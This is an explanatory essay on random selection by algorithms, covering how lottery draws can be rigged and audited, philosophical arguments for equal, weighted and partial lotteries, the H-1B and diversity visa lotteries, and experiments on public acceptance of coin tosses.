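# Random Decisions by Algorithms: What Makes Them Legitimate, Auditable and Open to Challenge

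## What a decision by lottery is, and what people must be able to check

A lottery is a decision rule that gives each eligible person a stated probability of selection and lets chance decide. The odds may be equal or, in a weighted lottery, higher for some people than for others. Ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence filled public offices by lot, the United States drafted soldiers for the Vietnam War by lottery, and many countries now use lotteries to pick jurors or hand out visas. *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (2020), which collects several of these examples, gives the usual justification that if a good must go to one person rather than another, and money cannot compensate the loser, a random choice is fair to both before the draw.

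Officials were slow to let computers draw lots, because anyone can watch balls come out of an urn. But some tasks need more random numbers than an urn can supply, and Lalev (2018) observes in *Distributed Random Number Generation for the Needs of Public Governance* that assigning court cases to judges is one of them. Software makes the draw fast and cheap, but nobody can see it happen.

### The steps of a lottery

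One example is the United States Diversity Visa Lottery, which was set up to grant 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries with few recent immigrants. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article on the oversight of automated decisions, describes how the State Department ran the lottery. Its account can be divided into seven steps.

1. Eligibility rule: a statute lays down who may enter.
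2. Pool: the applications form the list from which the department draws, grouped by country of birth.
3. Odds: a formula based on recent immigration fixes how many people to take from each country. That number, divided by the number of applicants from the country, gives each applicant's odds.
4. Seed: the software needs random input from somewhere. In this lottery it came from the computer's operating system.
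5. Calculation: the program uses the random input to put each country's applicants in order.
6. Result: the people at the top of each list win.
7. Effect on the person: a winner goes through screening and, if eligible, receives a visa. Winning can also do harm. Some people suspect that the draw favours friends of the US government, and a winner may face reprisals at home as a supposed collaborator.

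Steps four and five need more explanation. An ordinary program cannot produce true randomness by itself, so it runs a pseudorandom generator. The generator turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is the same each time the seed is reused. Suppose sixteen applicants, numbered 0 to 15, compete for three places, and the generator produces each new number by multiplying the previous one by 5, adding 3, and keeping the remainder after division by 16. Seed 7 gives 38, which leaves a remainder of 6. The next two numbers are 1 and 8, so applicants 6, 1 and 8 win places. With seed 2, applicants 13, 4 and 7 win instead.

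Real generators are far more complicated and use far longer seeds, but the toy version has the same important features. Each applicant wins under exactly three of the sixteen possible seeds, so if every seed is equally likely to be picked, everyone has a 3 in 16 chance. But anyone who can choose the seed can choose the winners. For example, they can give applicant 11 a place by choosing seed 1, 6 or 8. A generator alone is therefore no reason to trust the draw. Onofri, Shternshis and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* that a generator turns every question a verifier might ask into a question about the seed.

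A hash function is a public calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint, such that nobody can find a second file with the same one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If an authority publishes the fingerprint of its applicant list before a draw, and someone later adds a name or alters a birth date, the fingerprint of the altered list will not match the published one. The same method can bind an authority to a value that it keeps hidden for now, which is called a commitment.

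### Why a rigged result looks like an honest one

Suppose that a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100, and the official in charge reports tails. Nobody can show from the result that anything improper happened, because one honest toss in a hundred comes up tails. Kroll and colleagues use this example to illustrate that any result chance alone could have produced looks, on its face, like the result of an honest draw. The official may have tossed the coin once, but he may also have named the side he wanted without tossing it, or tossed many coins and rearranged his cases so that each got the result he wanted.

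With software, the easiest fraud is repeated drawing, in which the operator runs the draw several times in secret and publishes only the result they prefer. If a person's honest chance is *p* and the operator makes *k* secret runs, the chance that at least one run selects that person is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For someone with a 1 in 138 chance, 96 runs raise the chance above one half and 412 runs raise it to 95 percent. Nobody could do this quickly with a tumbler of balls, but Kroll and colleagues note that a computer can go through thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. The fraud is also possible without a computer. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (Stern, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical official who films two drawings from a transparent urn and broadcasts the one he likes.

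Bulgarian courts used software that let a user repeat a draw until it gave the judge they wanted. From 2007 the law required the courts to assign cases to judges electronically and at random, in response to public fears that court superiors were picking loyal judges for particular cases. Late in 2014 LawChoice, the program that most courts used, came under investigation. According to Lalev, a user could copy the program's data files, make the draw, and restore the copy if the wrong judge came up. The first draw then left no trace, and the final assignment would still have been a genuine output of the program.

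An honest draw can look rigged for the same reason. The US Internal Revenue Service picks a few tax returns at random for intensive audits under its National Research Program, which collects data on how well taxpayers comply. The returns it picked for 2017 and 2019 included those of James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former heads of the FBI whom the Trump administration had fired. The Washington Times (2022) reports that the odds for taxpayers in the group most likely to be picked were 1 in 138 for 2017 and 1 in 202 for 2019. Even if both men belonged to those groups, and the two draws were independent, the chance of selecting both was 1 in 27,876. But people calculated these odds after seeing the names, and a president has many critics, so the chance that *some* such pair would be picked was a good deal higher.

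The result could not settle the matter, so investigators had to look at the process. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the programs, interviewed officials, and found no misconduct. An outside contractor repeated the selection procedure and confirmed that it was random. Yet according to Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds*, resource shortages had led staff to depart from the established procedure in ways that might have let someone target specific returns. In December 2022 the inspector general was still looking into how staff had selected the seed numbers. This was the right thing to investigate, because repeating a draw can show that a given seed produces the announced names, but not whether anyone tried other seeds first.

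### Why publishing the code is not enough

Publishing the source code, the remedy people most often propose, is not enough for decisions that involve chance, even if the operator also discloses the inputs, the operating environment and the results. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a fully transparent program that assigns a random number to each participant and selects those with the lowest numbers. Anyone can read the code and agree that it is fair, but it produces different numbers on every run, so nobody can reproduce the announced result or tell from the code whether this program produced it. The diversity visa software appears to have had this defect, in addition to the programming errors that spoiled its 2012 draw. Log files are of limited help because the operator can edit them.

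None of this justifies secrecy. Brazilian law requires courts to distribute cases publicly, by electronic draw. As of 2020, however, the country's supreme court had refused repeated requests for details of its software, citing industrial secrecy among other reasons. Silva, Simplicio and colleagues (2020), in *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems*, found no technical grounds for the refusal, because a sound draw stays sound when everyone knows how it works. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn more generally that decision-makers can protect themselves by invoking trade secrets or the danger that people will game the system. They argue that regulators should not take such claims at face value. The gaming argument is particularly weak for the random step of a lottery, because a person who knows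 how the toy generator above works, but not its seed, still knows nothing about who will win.

### Five properties of a trustworthy draw

People should be able to check the five properties below. The first four come from Kroll and colleagues, and the fifth comes from Stern and colleagues, who call it statistical honesty.

| Property | Step it protects | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls the outcome | Seed | The operator picks a seed under which a favourite wins |
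| Nobody can predict the outcome | Pool | Someone who knows the seed early puts a favourite in a winning position on the list |
| The draw happens once and binds the operator | Result | The operator draws repeatedly and publishes the best run |
| A checker can reproduce the draw | Calculation | Nobody can tell computed winners from invented ones |
| The real odds equal the stated odds | Odds, and the calculation that applies them | Some people have better chances than the rule gives them |

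A draw can have some of these properties and lack others. The Vietnam draft lottery was held in public, with calendar dates on balls in a transparent urn, but it did not give the odds the public had been promised. Later analysis found a significant bias toward dates late in the year, whose balls had gone into the urn last. Software can also give unequal odds, even with a perfectly random seed. If a program draws a number from 0 to 15 and uses the remainder after division by ten to choose among ten people numbered 0 to 9, persons 0 to 5 each win on two of the numbers and persons 6 to 9 on only one. Such errors can go unnoticed partly because they favour nobody in particular, so nobody has a motive to look for them.

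The draw must be impossible to predict beforehand but easy to recompute afterwards (the second and fourth properties). To achieve both, the operator first fixes the pool and the program, then obtains the seed from a source it does not control, such as a public throw of dice or a randomness beacon (a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times), and finally gives the seed to checkers.

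Cryptographers who work on public random numbers use similar lists. Onofri and colleagues want a verifier to be able to confirm that a value came from correct execution, has the right distribution even under attack, could not be predicted early, and is the only value for its time. *SoK*, a survey of randomness beacons by Raikwar and Gligoroski (2022), lists availability among the standard requirements, meaning that the service has to deliver. Availability matters in a lottery too, because an operator who can look at a result, declare a technical failure and start again has in effect obtained a second draw.

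These properties mostly serve what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the operator applied the same rule, fixed in advance, to everyone. They break it into four requirements: every decision used the same policy; the operator specified and recorded that policy before knowing whom it would affect; anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce each decision; and no interested party controlled the random inputs. Procedural regularity is only a baseline, because a lottery can meet all four requirements and still use an unjust eligibility rule.

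### How the purpose changes the check

How much each of the five properties matters can depend on the lottery's purpose. When the purpose is fair division, as with visas or school places, the losers need the most assurance. They need to know that their names were in the pool, that their odds were as stated, and that nobody manipulated the seed.

Tax audits and airport searches use chance to prevent gaming. Tax evaders can't prepare for an audit if they don't know whether one is coming. The odds need not be equal, and the authority may reasonably give riskier returns higher odds. It matters most that neither the public nor the staff can predict who will be selected. Publishing the full method can defeat the purpose if it reveals which signs of fraud raise a return's odds, so an inspector or a court with confidential access may have to do some of the checking.

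Courts assign judges by lot to protect the choice from bribery and pressure. A lottery does not guarantee that protection. According to *Mechanism Design and Blockchains*, bribery in Renaissance Florence went so far that offices were in effect for sale. The threat comes from insiders and those who can pay them, so checks should focus on who controls the seed and whether anyone drew more than once. A court could safely give an overloaded judge lower odds, as long as it fixed the odds beforehand and no litigant or superior could influence who got the case.

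A sample can represent the population even if some people are more likely to be selected than others. The National Research Program, for example, divides taxpayers into 88 groups with different odds, giving higher earners a greater chance of selection. Analysts who know the odds can correct for them. But leaving a group out of the pool, as when a jury list omits part of the population, is a serious defect that inspecting the seed will not reveal.

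### Legitimacy, auditability and contestability

Legitimacy can mean the decision-maker's right to decide in this way (the normative sense) or acceptance by the people affected (the sociological sense), and a lottery can easily have one without the other. After the LawChoice investigation, Bulgaria centralised the random selection of judges and made it harder to delete data without a trace. Lalev reports that these measures reassured the public, but the program and its data were still on a single computer, which its administrator could manipulate. The courts had regained acceptance, but it was not justified because the selection was still not independent of their own staff.

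Stern and colleagues discuss computerised jury selection in the United States. Later analyses of the draws found no significant bias, but the authorities never released the code. Mistrust and resentment followed, according to Stern and colleagues, who do not measure the mistrust, so its extent is uncertain. Arguably, a public body that gives citizens no means of checking a draw also has a weaker right to decide by lot, even if everyone has an equal chance.

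A draw can also be auditable without being contestable, or the reverse. It is auditable if an outsider can establish whether the operator followed the stated procedure, and contestable if an affected person can challenge a result and obtain a remedy if it was wrong. Suppose a school authority publishes its program, its seed and a coded applicant list, but its rules make every result final. A parent can recompute the draw and discover that her child should have had a place, but she has no way to get the result corrected. Now suppose another authority hears every appeal and can award places, but kept no record of its seed. A parent there gets a hearing, but the panel cannot find out whether the draw was run as announced.

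## Deciding whether chance should choose, and with what odds

An authority can be wrong to hold a lottery even if it runs the lottery flawlessly. Drawing lots to decide whether a defendant is guilty, for example, would be unjustified however well the random seed was checked. So before anyone compiles a pool, the authority has to decide whether to use a lottery and, if so, what odds to give each person.

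### The argument from claims

The philosopher John Broome published an influential argument for lotteries in 1990. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) restates it and applies it to decisions that rely on algorithms. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some people have a claim to a good, meaning that others owe it to them as a matter of fairness. A claim can rest on need, desert or merit.
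2. Fairness is comparative. It requires the authority to respect each claim in proportion to its strength, so people with equal claims should get equal treatment.
3. Some goods cannot be divided, and there are too few for everyone. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, one of them will go without.
4. A chance of getting the good is the next best thing to getting it. Broome calls it a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.
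5. The authority should therefore give everyone with a claim some chance, and give better chances to people with stronger claims.

A claim is different from a benefit. Suppose the kidney would give one patient slightly more years of life than the other. An official who cares only about the total years gives it to the first and owes the second no further explanation. On Broome's view, the second patient still had a claim, and the official overrode it. A claim is also weaker than a right, which settles what the official must do regardless of how other people's cases compare.

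The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. A patient who loses the draw is exactly as ill as she would have been if the official had picked the other patient directly, so it is fair to ask what she received. The best answer is that before the draw she had a valuable chance of being picked, and she could rightly have complained if the official had taken it from her to give a certainty to someone with no better claim. This answer works only if her chance was real, because she got nothing if the official rigged the draw.

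Broome favours a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better odds. He argues that if people with exactly equal claims must have equal chances, it is implausible that someone whose claim falls just short should have none. The common objection that chance ignores need and merit is a good one against an equal lottery among people whose claims are clearly unequal, but Broome does not propose that.

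Brad Hooker replied in 2005 that a weighted lottery can still produce a great unfairness. Suppose a single dose of medicine could save either one patient's life or another patient's finger. The second patient has some claim to it, so a weighted lottery gives him some chance, and if he wins, the first patient dies. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed outright, the weakest fail outright, and chance decides only among the claims near the cut-off.

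Another complaint is that officials who draw lots evade responsibility, because they can say that the computer chose and nobody has to defend the result. But somebody still decided who could enter, how many places there were and what odds each person had, and can be asked to defend those decisions. The complaint has more force when officials could have found out who needed the good most but drew lots to save themselves the work, because they are then at fault for treating people as equal without checking.

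Critics can also object that a lottery gives the loser no reasons. An authority can tell her the rule, her odds and why it set them, but it can't tell her why she lost and her neighbour won, because there is no such reason. This objection is sometimes decisive. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal justice, because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on his own case and is not competing with other defendants for a limited number of acquittals. Where people do compete for a scarce good, ranking them by score often does little better at giving the loser a reason. An applicant who learns that she scored 71.3 and the last successful applicant scored 71.4 has received a reason, but a poor one if the test can't measure differences that small.

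### Uncertain scores

Jain and colleagues add an argument about scores like these to Broome's. Authorities and firms increasingly use machine learning to estimate how strong each person's claim is, for example by predicting how long a patient will survive or whether an applicant will do well in a job. They then rank people by score and take the top ones. Jain and colleagues object that the cut-off treats uncertain scores as exact.

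The uncertainty has several sources. The recorded facts about a person may not distinguish her from people with different prospects. In a standard US census dataset that researchers use to practise predicting high and low incomes, 95 percent of people have recorded characteristics that occur among both high and low earners. A person may also belong to a group with few examples in the training data. Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, so whether she is selected depends on which model the developer happened to keep. Sometimes adding or removing one other person in the training data radically changes a prediction.

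Uncertainty in the scores is not enough to justify drawing lots, because an employer who wants the best workforce still does best on average by hiring the highest scorers, however rough the scores are. Jain and colleagues reply that this gain may be illusory, because the scores cannot support such fine distinctions.

Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003, covering 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance, to test how much a lottery would worsen the targeting of help. They imagined a job-search scheme with room for a quarter of these people, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. About 44 percent did stay unemployed that long, so an equal lottery would have given about 44 percent of its places to the intended group. Giving places to the quarter with the highest predicted risk raised that share to 63.3 percent, averaged over three kinds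 of model. A partial lottery lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points. In that version, people above the 87.5th percentile of predicted risk got half the places outright, and those between the 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles drew lots for the rest.

In the comparisons that Jain and colleagues tabulate, the plain cut-off always did slightly better than any lottery, so the scores contained some information even near the cut-off. The size of the loss also depended on the model. With decision trees, a lottery that covered about three-quarters of the places and drew on people nearest the cut-off lost 4 points. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how much fairness to the people near the cut-off is worth, which cannot be determined from the data.

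### One rule used everywhere

The case for chance is stronger when many decision-makers use the same scores. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022), on whom Jain and colleagues draw, worry about people whom one arbitrary rule excludes everywhere. An applicant loses one job if a single employer uses a bad rule, but she may not find work at all if every employer in the industry uses it. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring software, so the danger is realistic.

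Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all ten use the same ranking, they all pick the same people, and 75 percent of applicants get no interviews. If each employer instead holds its own lottery with equal odds, an applicant has a 0.75^10 chance, or about 6 percent, of getting no interviews. The total number of interviews is the same, but many more people get at least one. Jain and colleagues simulated less drastic versions of this. In one, with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery reduced the share of people rejected by everyone by more than 20 percent and lowered expected performance by about 2 percent.

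The draws have to be independent for this to work. If the software vendor made one random selection and sold it to all ten employers, the same applicants would again be rejected by all of them. The reason for rejection also matters. If the shared rule correctly rejects someone who cannot do the job, ten rejections are no more unjust than one, and a lottery would only give some employers worse staff.

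Exclusion can also build up over time. Someone who gets one opportunity becomes a stronger candidate for the next, so an early mistake can affect every later decision. Jain and colleagues argue that lotteries can weaken this effect too, at least when many people begin with similar claims and the first success brings a large enough advantage.

Jain and colleagues reject the inconsistency of human judgment as a substitute for deliberate randomization. Two judges often disagree about the same case, and one judge may disagree with his own earlier decisions, but this variation follows no stated odds. Where officials are biased, the unfavorable decisions also fall mostly on the same groups.

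### Equal, weighted and partial lotteries

In a small example, five people apply for two places on a training course, and a model estimates their chances of completing it at 90, 62, 60, 58 and 20 percent. The table shows each person's chance of a place under each design, in percent. In the weighted lottery, the organiser draws two people one after the other, using the estimates as weights. In the partial lottery, the first person gets a place outright and the next three have equal chances of the other.

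| Estimated chance of completing | Top two scores | Equal lottery | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 40 | 58 | 100 |
| 62 | 100 | 40 | 44 | 33 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 42 | 33 |
| 58 | 0 | 40 | 41 | 33 |
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| **Places leading to completion, if the scores are right** | 76 | 58 | 66 | 75 |

An equal lottery makes sense when everyone eligible has roughly the same claim, or when nobody can measure the differences. It is also the easiest kind to explain. Here it ignores a good deal of information, because it gives the person at 20 percent the same chance as the person at 90 percent.

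A weighted lottery gives everyone with a claim a chance, but the strongest candidate often loses. It also requires someone to put a number on each claim, and some philosophers reject weighted lotteries because they doubt anyone can. Jain and colleagues answer that every other way of allocating scarce goods faces the same difficulty. That is true, but a ranking needs only the order of people's claims, while a weighted lottery also depends on how much the claims differ.

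The partial lottery gives up almost nothing in this example, because it randomises only where the scores are nearly tied. But it has cut-offs too. If a sixth person had applied with a score of 57, the organiser would have had to explain why she had no chance when someone with 58 had a one-in-three chance. Broome's complaint about near-equal claims therefore still applies, but lower down the list.

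Jain and colleagues describe a method that reduces the problem. They trained 11 models on different random samples of the data, gave places outright to people whom all 11 put in the top group, and drew lots among people whom only some of the models put there. A person's weight in the lottery rose with the number of models that put them in the top group, so someone chosen by a single model had a small chance, and there was no sudden drop from a good chance to none. On the Swiss data, using a type of model called a random forest, this lottery allocated 32 percent of the places and lost 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for a lottery of the same size among the people closest to the cut-off.

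### Why double weight does not double the chance

Anyone who sets up a weighted lottery has to state each entrant's odds of winning, which are not the same as the weights. Suppose Ana has weight 2, Ben and Carla have weight 1 each, and the organiser draws two winners, removing the first before drawing the second.

Ana wins the first place with probability 2/4. If she loses it, Ben or Carla has won it and left the draw, so she has 2 of the 3 remaining units of weight. Her total chance of a place is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6, or 83 percent. Ben wins the first place with probability 1/4. If Ana wins it (probability 1/2), his chance of the second is 1/2, and if Carla wins it (probability 1/4), his chance of the second is 1/3. His total is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 = 7/12, or 58 percent, and Carla's is the same.

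With two places available, Ana has twice Ben's weight but only 1.43 times his chance of getting one. With one place, her chance would be double his, 50 percent against 25. With three, everybody gets a place and her extra weight makes no difference. In general, weights matter less as the number of places grows, because nobody's chance can go above 100 percent. To give Ana double Ben's chance when there are two places, the organiser would have to guarantee her one and let Ben and Carla toss a coin for the other.

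This affects Broome's proposal too. Jain and colleagues give a procedure that draws winners one at a time, weighting each person in proportion to the strength of their claim. It satisfies their two formal conditions, that stronger claims have greater weight and every claim has some weight. But when there is more than one place, people's chances of winning are not proportional to their claims. An authority that announces "double weight" should therefore also publish the chances it expects people to have, since most people will take the announcement to mean double the chance.

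### Objecting to chance, to the odds, or to the draw

People who call a lottery unfair may mean different things. Some think chance should not decide the matter, so better software will not satisfy them. Others accept a lottery but want different odds. Still others accept both the lottery and its odds but believe the operator made a mistake or cheated. The programming errors that spoiled the 2012 diversity visa draw were a good reason to demand a new draw, but they had no bearing on whether the United States should give out visas by lot. Two recent American disputes have mostly been about the first two complaints.

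### The H-1B visa: a dispute about the odds

The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign workers temporarily in occupations that require a degree. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. Demand has exceeded supply for more than a decade, and the government used to choose at random, with no regard to pay. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a regulation that took effect on 27 February 2026, replaced this with a weighted lottery.

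The weights depend on four official wage levels, from entry-level to fully competent, which the government sets separately for each occupation and area. A worker whose offered salary reaches only Level I gets one entry in the pool, and workers at Levels II, III and IV get two, three and four. Each person can win only once. If several employers register the same person, the lowest wage level among their registrations counts.

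The department estimated each person's odds by assuming that 320,711 people would enter and officials would select 94,900. Its estimates are exactly proportional to each person's number of entries, which cannot be quite right, as the example of Ana, Ben and Carla shows. A footnote in the regulation describes them as simple approximations. The last column below corrects them, using the department's totals and its expected mix of wage levels.

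| Wage level | Entries | Old lottery | Department's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 29.59% | 15.29% | about 17% |
| II | 2 | 29.59% | 30.58% | about 31% |
| III | 3 | 29.59% | 45.87% | about 43% |
| IV | 4 | 29.59% | 61.16% | about 52% |

The corrected estimate assumes that officials shuffle all the entries and go down the list until they have 94,900 different people. They reach that number after about 17 percent of the entries, so a person with one entry has about a 17 percent chance. A person with four entries loses only if all four are further down, which has probability 0.83^4, or about 0.48. Her chance of being selected is therefore about 52 percent, roughly three times that of a person with one entry, not four times. Both estimates treat the draw as a single stage, but it has two, and the second gives holders of advanced US degrees another chance.

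The department's reasons have little to do with claims in Broome's sense. It argued that Congress created the visa to fill shortages of highly skilled labour, that pay is a reasonable sign of skill, and that pure chance had helped companies bring in cheaper workers, harming Americans. It also wanted to encourage employers to offer higher pay. That incentive would weaken as employers raised pay, because if every worker reached Level IV, all would have four entries and equal odds again.

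A regulation issued in January 2021 would have gone further and filled the places from the highest wage level down. A court struck it down that September because the government had issued it improperly, without ruling on the other arguments against it. The department now says that this ranking was reasonable but would have left entry-level workers, some of them highly skilled, with little or no opportunity. In effect, it moved from a cut-off to a weighted lottery for a reason close to Broome's, that people ranked lower should still have some chance.

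Most critical commenters objected to the odds. They called the new system "pay-to-play" and said it would hurt recent graduates, small firms and low-paying fields. The department replied that the old lottery had been unfair as well, both to American workers and to employers who offered high wages and lost. One commenter objected to chance itself, because even a worker with a $300,000 offer could not be certain of a visa. The department answered that it had kept chance in the system so that employers could still hire at every wage level.

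The most damaging criticism was that wage levels compare workers with others in the same occupation, as Jeremy Neufeld of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, pointed out. Some people at Level IV earn less than the median American wage, while some at Level I are among the best-paid workers in the country. Commenters cited an estimate that large outsourcing companies, which the reform was supposed to restrain, would win about 8 percent more visas. The department replied that the lottery uses the salary an employer offers, which may be above the official level of the job. That answers only part of the criticism, because officials still compare the salary with others in the same occupation and area. A well-paid junior employee in a lucrative profession can therefore have one entry while a modestly paid senior employee in another profession has four.

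As the first draw approached, small businesses and their lawyers had called the weighting unlawful, but nobody had sued over it. The main reason was reportedly fear of government retaliation. The draw took place in March 2026. In July, the immigration agency declared the cap reached and ruled out a second draw that year, according to the law firm Mintz's notice *USCIS Announces FY2027 H-1B Cap Reached* (2026).

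The first results fit the department's aims, but they are hard to interpret. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, registrations fell by 38.5 percent, from 343,981 to 211,600. Only 17.7 percent of those selected were at the lowest wage level, and 71.5 percent held advanced US degrees, up from 57 percent the year before. In earlier years 28 percent of petitions were at the lowest level, but that figure is based on the job's official level rather than the salary offered, so it is not strictly comparable with the 17.7 percent.

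At the same time, employers faced a new $100,000 fee for workers hired from abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026). The fee probably discouraged some registrations and favoured foreign graduates already in the country, which would raise the share with US degrees regardless of the weights. Courts later ruled against the fee in litigation separate from any challenge to the lottery. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not released selection rates for the draw. Without them, nobody outside the government can tell what odds each of the four wage levels had. If officials selected about as many people as the department had assumed, the smaller pool improved everyone's chances and made extra entries less of an advantage than forecast.

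### The diversity visa: a dispute about chance itself

In December 2025 the Trump administration halted the diversity visa after the authorities identified the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University, a man who had received his green card through the visa lottery. President Trump had already called in 2017 for the lottery to be abolished and replaced with selection by merit, after another recipient killed eight people with a truck in New York.

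The security argument against chance is weak. Officials screen the winners, so if a dangerous person gets through, the screening has failed, and selecting people for their job skills would not necessarily have caught him. It might help a little, since an applicant with an employer and a career has more records to check. Two attacks among the recipients of tens of thousands of visas a year cannot show that these immigrants are more dangerous than others. Showing that would require comparing rates of serious crime between visa categories.

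The merit argument is an objection to using chance at all, and its strength depends on what the visas are for. If the aim is to admit people from countries that send few immigrants, an engineer has no obviously better claim than a nurse from the same country, and a lottery that gives them equal odds is reasonable. Someone who thinks the United States should admit the most skilled applicants is arguing for a different visa, which is a matter for Congress.

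The halt hurt two groups, which ended up in different lawsuits. The first had already won the 2026 draw and would lose their chance at a visa if officials did not issue it by 30 September 2026. In late August Judge Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, partly granted the plaintiffs' request in *Medani v. Trump* and ordered officials to resume processing. According to Direct Message News' *After a California federal court ordered Diversity Visa processing resumed* (2026), about 53,939 prospective applicants from African countries still faced the deadline. The draw had already selected the people in this group, so their dispute was about the government withholding the benefit of the result, and no longer about whether to select people by chance.

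The second group wanted to enter the 2027 lottery. The Post's *American Dream on Hold* (2026) recounts that the State Department announced changes to the entry process in November 2025 but never opened registration. Red Eagle Law, a California firm that represents diversity visa winners, sued in August 2026. A federal judge ordered the department to open registration on 1 November and, according to Sanchez's *Appeals Court Halts Order to Reopen 2027 Visa Lottery Program* (2026), to notify the winners by 3 December.

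On 29 October the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended that order while the government appeals. *Green Card Update* (Rahman, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that the department had not opened registration and had not explained why, "effectively canceling" the lottery, and that they did not endorse this. They ruled for the government because they thought the law firm was probably not among those whose interests the statute protects, and so had no right to sue. At the end of October the appeal was still pending and registration had no date. The ruling did not decide whether the government may refuse to hold a lottery that Congress has provided for, or whether someone who wanted to enter it could have sued instead.

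## How people judge decisions made by chance, by officials and by algorithms

People often agree that two candidates deserve the same chance but still refuse to let chance decide between them. Their resistance depends on what is at stake, how alike the candidates look, whether they suspect the official of bias, and what the researcher calls the draw. Much of this evidence comes from students judging hypothetical cases, so it may not predict how people react when their own money or career depends on the result.

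### Equal reasons, but no coin toss

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, all with students or other volunteers from Dutch universities and colleges. In the first, 119 students read about a hospital with one free intensive care unit and two crash victims who both need it to survive. One is a 32-year-old man who caused the crash, and the other is a 69-year-old woman who had the right of way. Some of the students judged whether the arguments for saving one victim were stronger, and 59 percent of this group called the arguments equally strong. The rest chose what the hospital should do, and only 17 percent wanted to toss a coin.

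Later experiments repeated the comparison with other questions and other cases.

| Case | Called the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Crash victims, most appropriate action | 59% | 17% |
| Crash victims, fairest action | 76% | 36% |
| Two patients, one kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Two authors, whose name goes first | 42% | 30% |
| Two friends, theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

A student who finds the arguments equally strong and then saves the young man is not necessarily inconsistent, because either choice is defensible when the reasons balance. But the students who picked a victim in the first experiment favoured the man by 31 to 17, so something besides the stated arguments probably influenced many of them. Most of the students did not want a coin toss, even though it would have excluded such influences.

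The paper's subtitle calls coin tosses "inappropriate but fair", but the data don't fully support "fair". When students had to name the fairest action, only about a third chose the coin, and another group rated its fairness at roughly 3 out of 10. They much more strongly supported the idea that both victims should have the same chance.

Courts have reacted in the same way to real coin tosses. Keren and Teigen mention that Michigan's supreme court publicly reprimanded a judge who flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. A New York judge also got into trouble for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. His critics objected that he had reached the sentence without reasoning, not that it was the wrong sentence.

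### Stakes and similarity

The table suggests that people mind the coin less when less is at stake. The share choosing it rose from 17 percent in the crash case to 30 percent in the authorship case and 52 percent in the entertainment case, a statistically significant trend. Keren and Teigen also conclude that the gap between judging and choosing disappears in the less serious cases, but the evidence for this is weak in the authorship case. The gap there was 12 points, and with only 127 students, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 28 points, a range that includes the gap in the kidney case.

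Making the bad outcome less certain had no effect on how many people chose to toss a coin. In one version, the hospital had a new unit that gave a patient an 80 percent chance of survival and an old one that gave 40 percent. About 29 percent chose to toss a coin for the new unit, compared with 31 percent when the patient who lost the toss was certain to die.

People may also reject chance because they hope to find a good reason if they think a little longer. To test this, Keren and Teigen told some students that neither doctor would give way, and support for the coin rose from 23 to 48 percent. When a colleague in the story asked whether there was any better way to decide, support rose to 40 percent. An authority that wants people to accept a lottery would therefore do well to explain what else it tried and why that failed to separate the candidates.

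Making the candidates similar did little by itself to make a coin toss more acceptable. Keren and Teigen replaced the crash victims with two middle-aged women and gave no facts to distinguish them. Students who saw only this case rated the coin's acceptability at 3.0 out of 10, no better than the 3.3 from students who saw only the young man and the older woman. But students who had already rated the first case gave the coin 5.5 for the two women, and those who saw the cases in the opposite order gave it 1.7 for the young man and the older woman. People seem to notice how little separates two candidates only when they have a contrasting case in mind. A rejected applicant usually sees only her own case, so she may not recognise a near-tie unless someone shows her what a clear difference would have looked like.

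### Objecting to the coin or to chance

The wording of the question mattered more than almost anything else. Keren and Teigen gave different students the same crash story and changed only the wording of the third option. Only 30 percent chose it when it was "toss a coin", compared with 67 percent for "use a random device" and 78 percent for giving both victims "an equal chance". A coin toss fits all three descriptions, so a survey that asks whether everyone should have an equal chance will probably overstate how many people would accept an actual draw.

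People seem to dislike a coin toss when the alternative is a reasoned choice, but to prefer it to other kinds of chance. In another experiment, students learned that the doctors had already decided to choose at random and had four ways to do it: toss a coin, have a nurse draw a name blindly, pick a room number, or ask the nurse to decide. The coin came first for both fairness, with 39 percent, and randomness, with 51 percent.

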